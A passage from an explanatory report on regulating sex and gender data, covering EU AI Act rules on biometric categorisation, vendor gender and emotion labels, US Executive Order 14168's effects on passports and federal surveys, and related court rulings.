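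These requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them for this category until December 2027 at the latest, so developers need to check which date applies.

The Act requires an organisation that uses biometric categorisation to tell the people exposed to it, except for some systems that the law permits for detecting crime. It set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this duty. For example, the owner of an advertising screen that guesses the gender of passers-by has to put up a notice, but the notice does not let anyone correct or refuse the label.

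The Act cannot have caused Google's withdrawal, because the Commission did not propose it until April 2021. It could have influenced Microsoft's, although Microsoft did not mention it. The clearest sign that the Act has affected a vendor is Amazon's warning to customers not to use its emotion labels in ways that break the Act. Amazon gives no such warning beside its gender labels, which is consistent with the Act's stricter treatment of emotion recognition. In the EU, data protection law has so far done more than the Act to enforce the guidance on gender, as in the Mousse judgment on train tickets.

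### US federal policy

The US government has moved in the opposite direction. On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14168, which made it federal policy to recognise two unchangeable sexes, male and female. Federal forms that ask for sex may offer only those two answers, and agencies may not ask for gender identity. The order overrode any guidance that agencies had been following.

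The order argued that law and policy should rest on biological facts, and that admitting men who identify as women to women's spaces, such as domestic abuse shelters, threatens women's safety and dignity. A supporter could add that a question that clearly asks for sex produces more consistent data than one that mixes sex and gender. These are reasons to record sex in some situations, but they are not reasons to leave gender identity out of an anonymous health survey, whose answers do not affect who can enter a shelter.

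The order soon affected forms and data. The State Department stopped issuing passports with an "X" and began to print the holder's sex at birth. Federal web designers lost their guidance on asking about gender identity. Less than three years earlier, TSA had announced body scanners without a male-or-female button. The National Crime Victimization Survey, which the government uses to estimate how often people are victims of crime, dropped its questions on gender identity. If the survey records only sex, researchers cannot use it to compare trans people's risk of violence with other people's.

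Courts have treated the passport policy and the removal of data differently. In *Orr v. Trump*, a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the passport policy for most of the people it affected in June 2025. The Supreme Court lifted that block on 6 November 2025 while the case continued, without making a final decision on whether the policy is lawful. The majority reasoned that showing sex at birth on a passport, like showing country of birth, records a historical fact. The three dissenting justices stressed the danger to trans travellers whose passports do not match how they look.

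The other case, *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management*, concerned health information that agencies had taken offline to comply with the order. In February 2025, a federal judge in Washington told them to restore web pages and datasets that doctors relied on. In July, the judge ruled that the removals were unlawful because the agencies had not properly considered the consequences. The ruling protects access to data the government has already collected but does not require agencies to ask about gender identity again.
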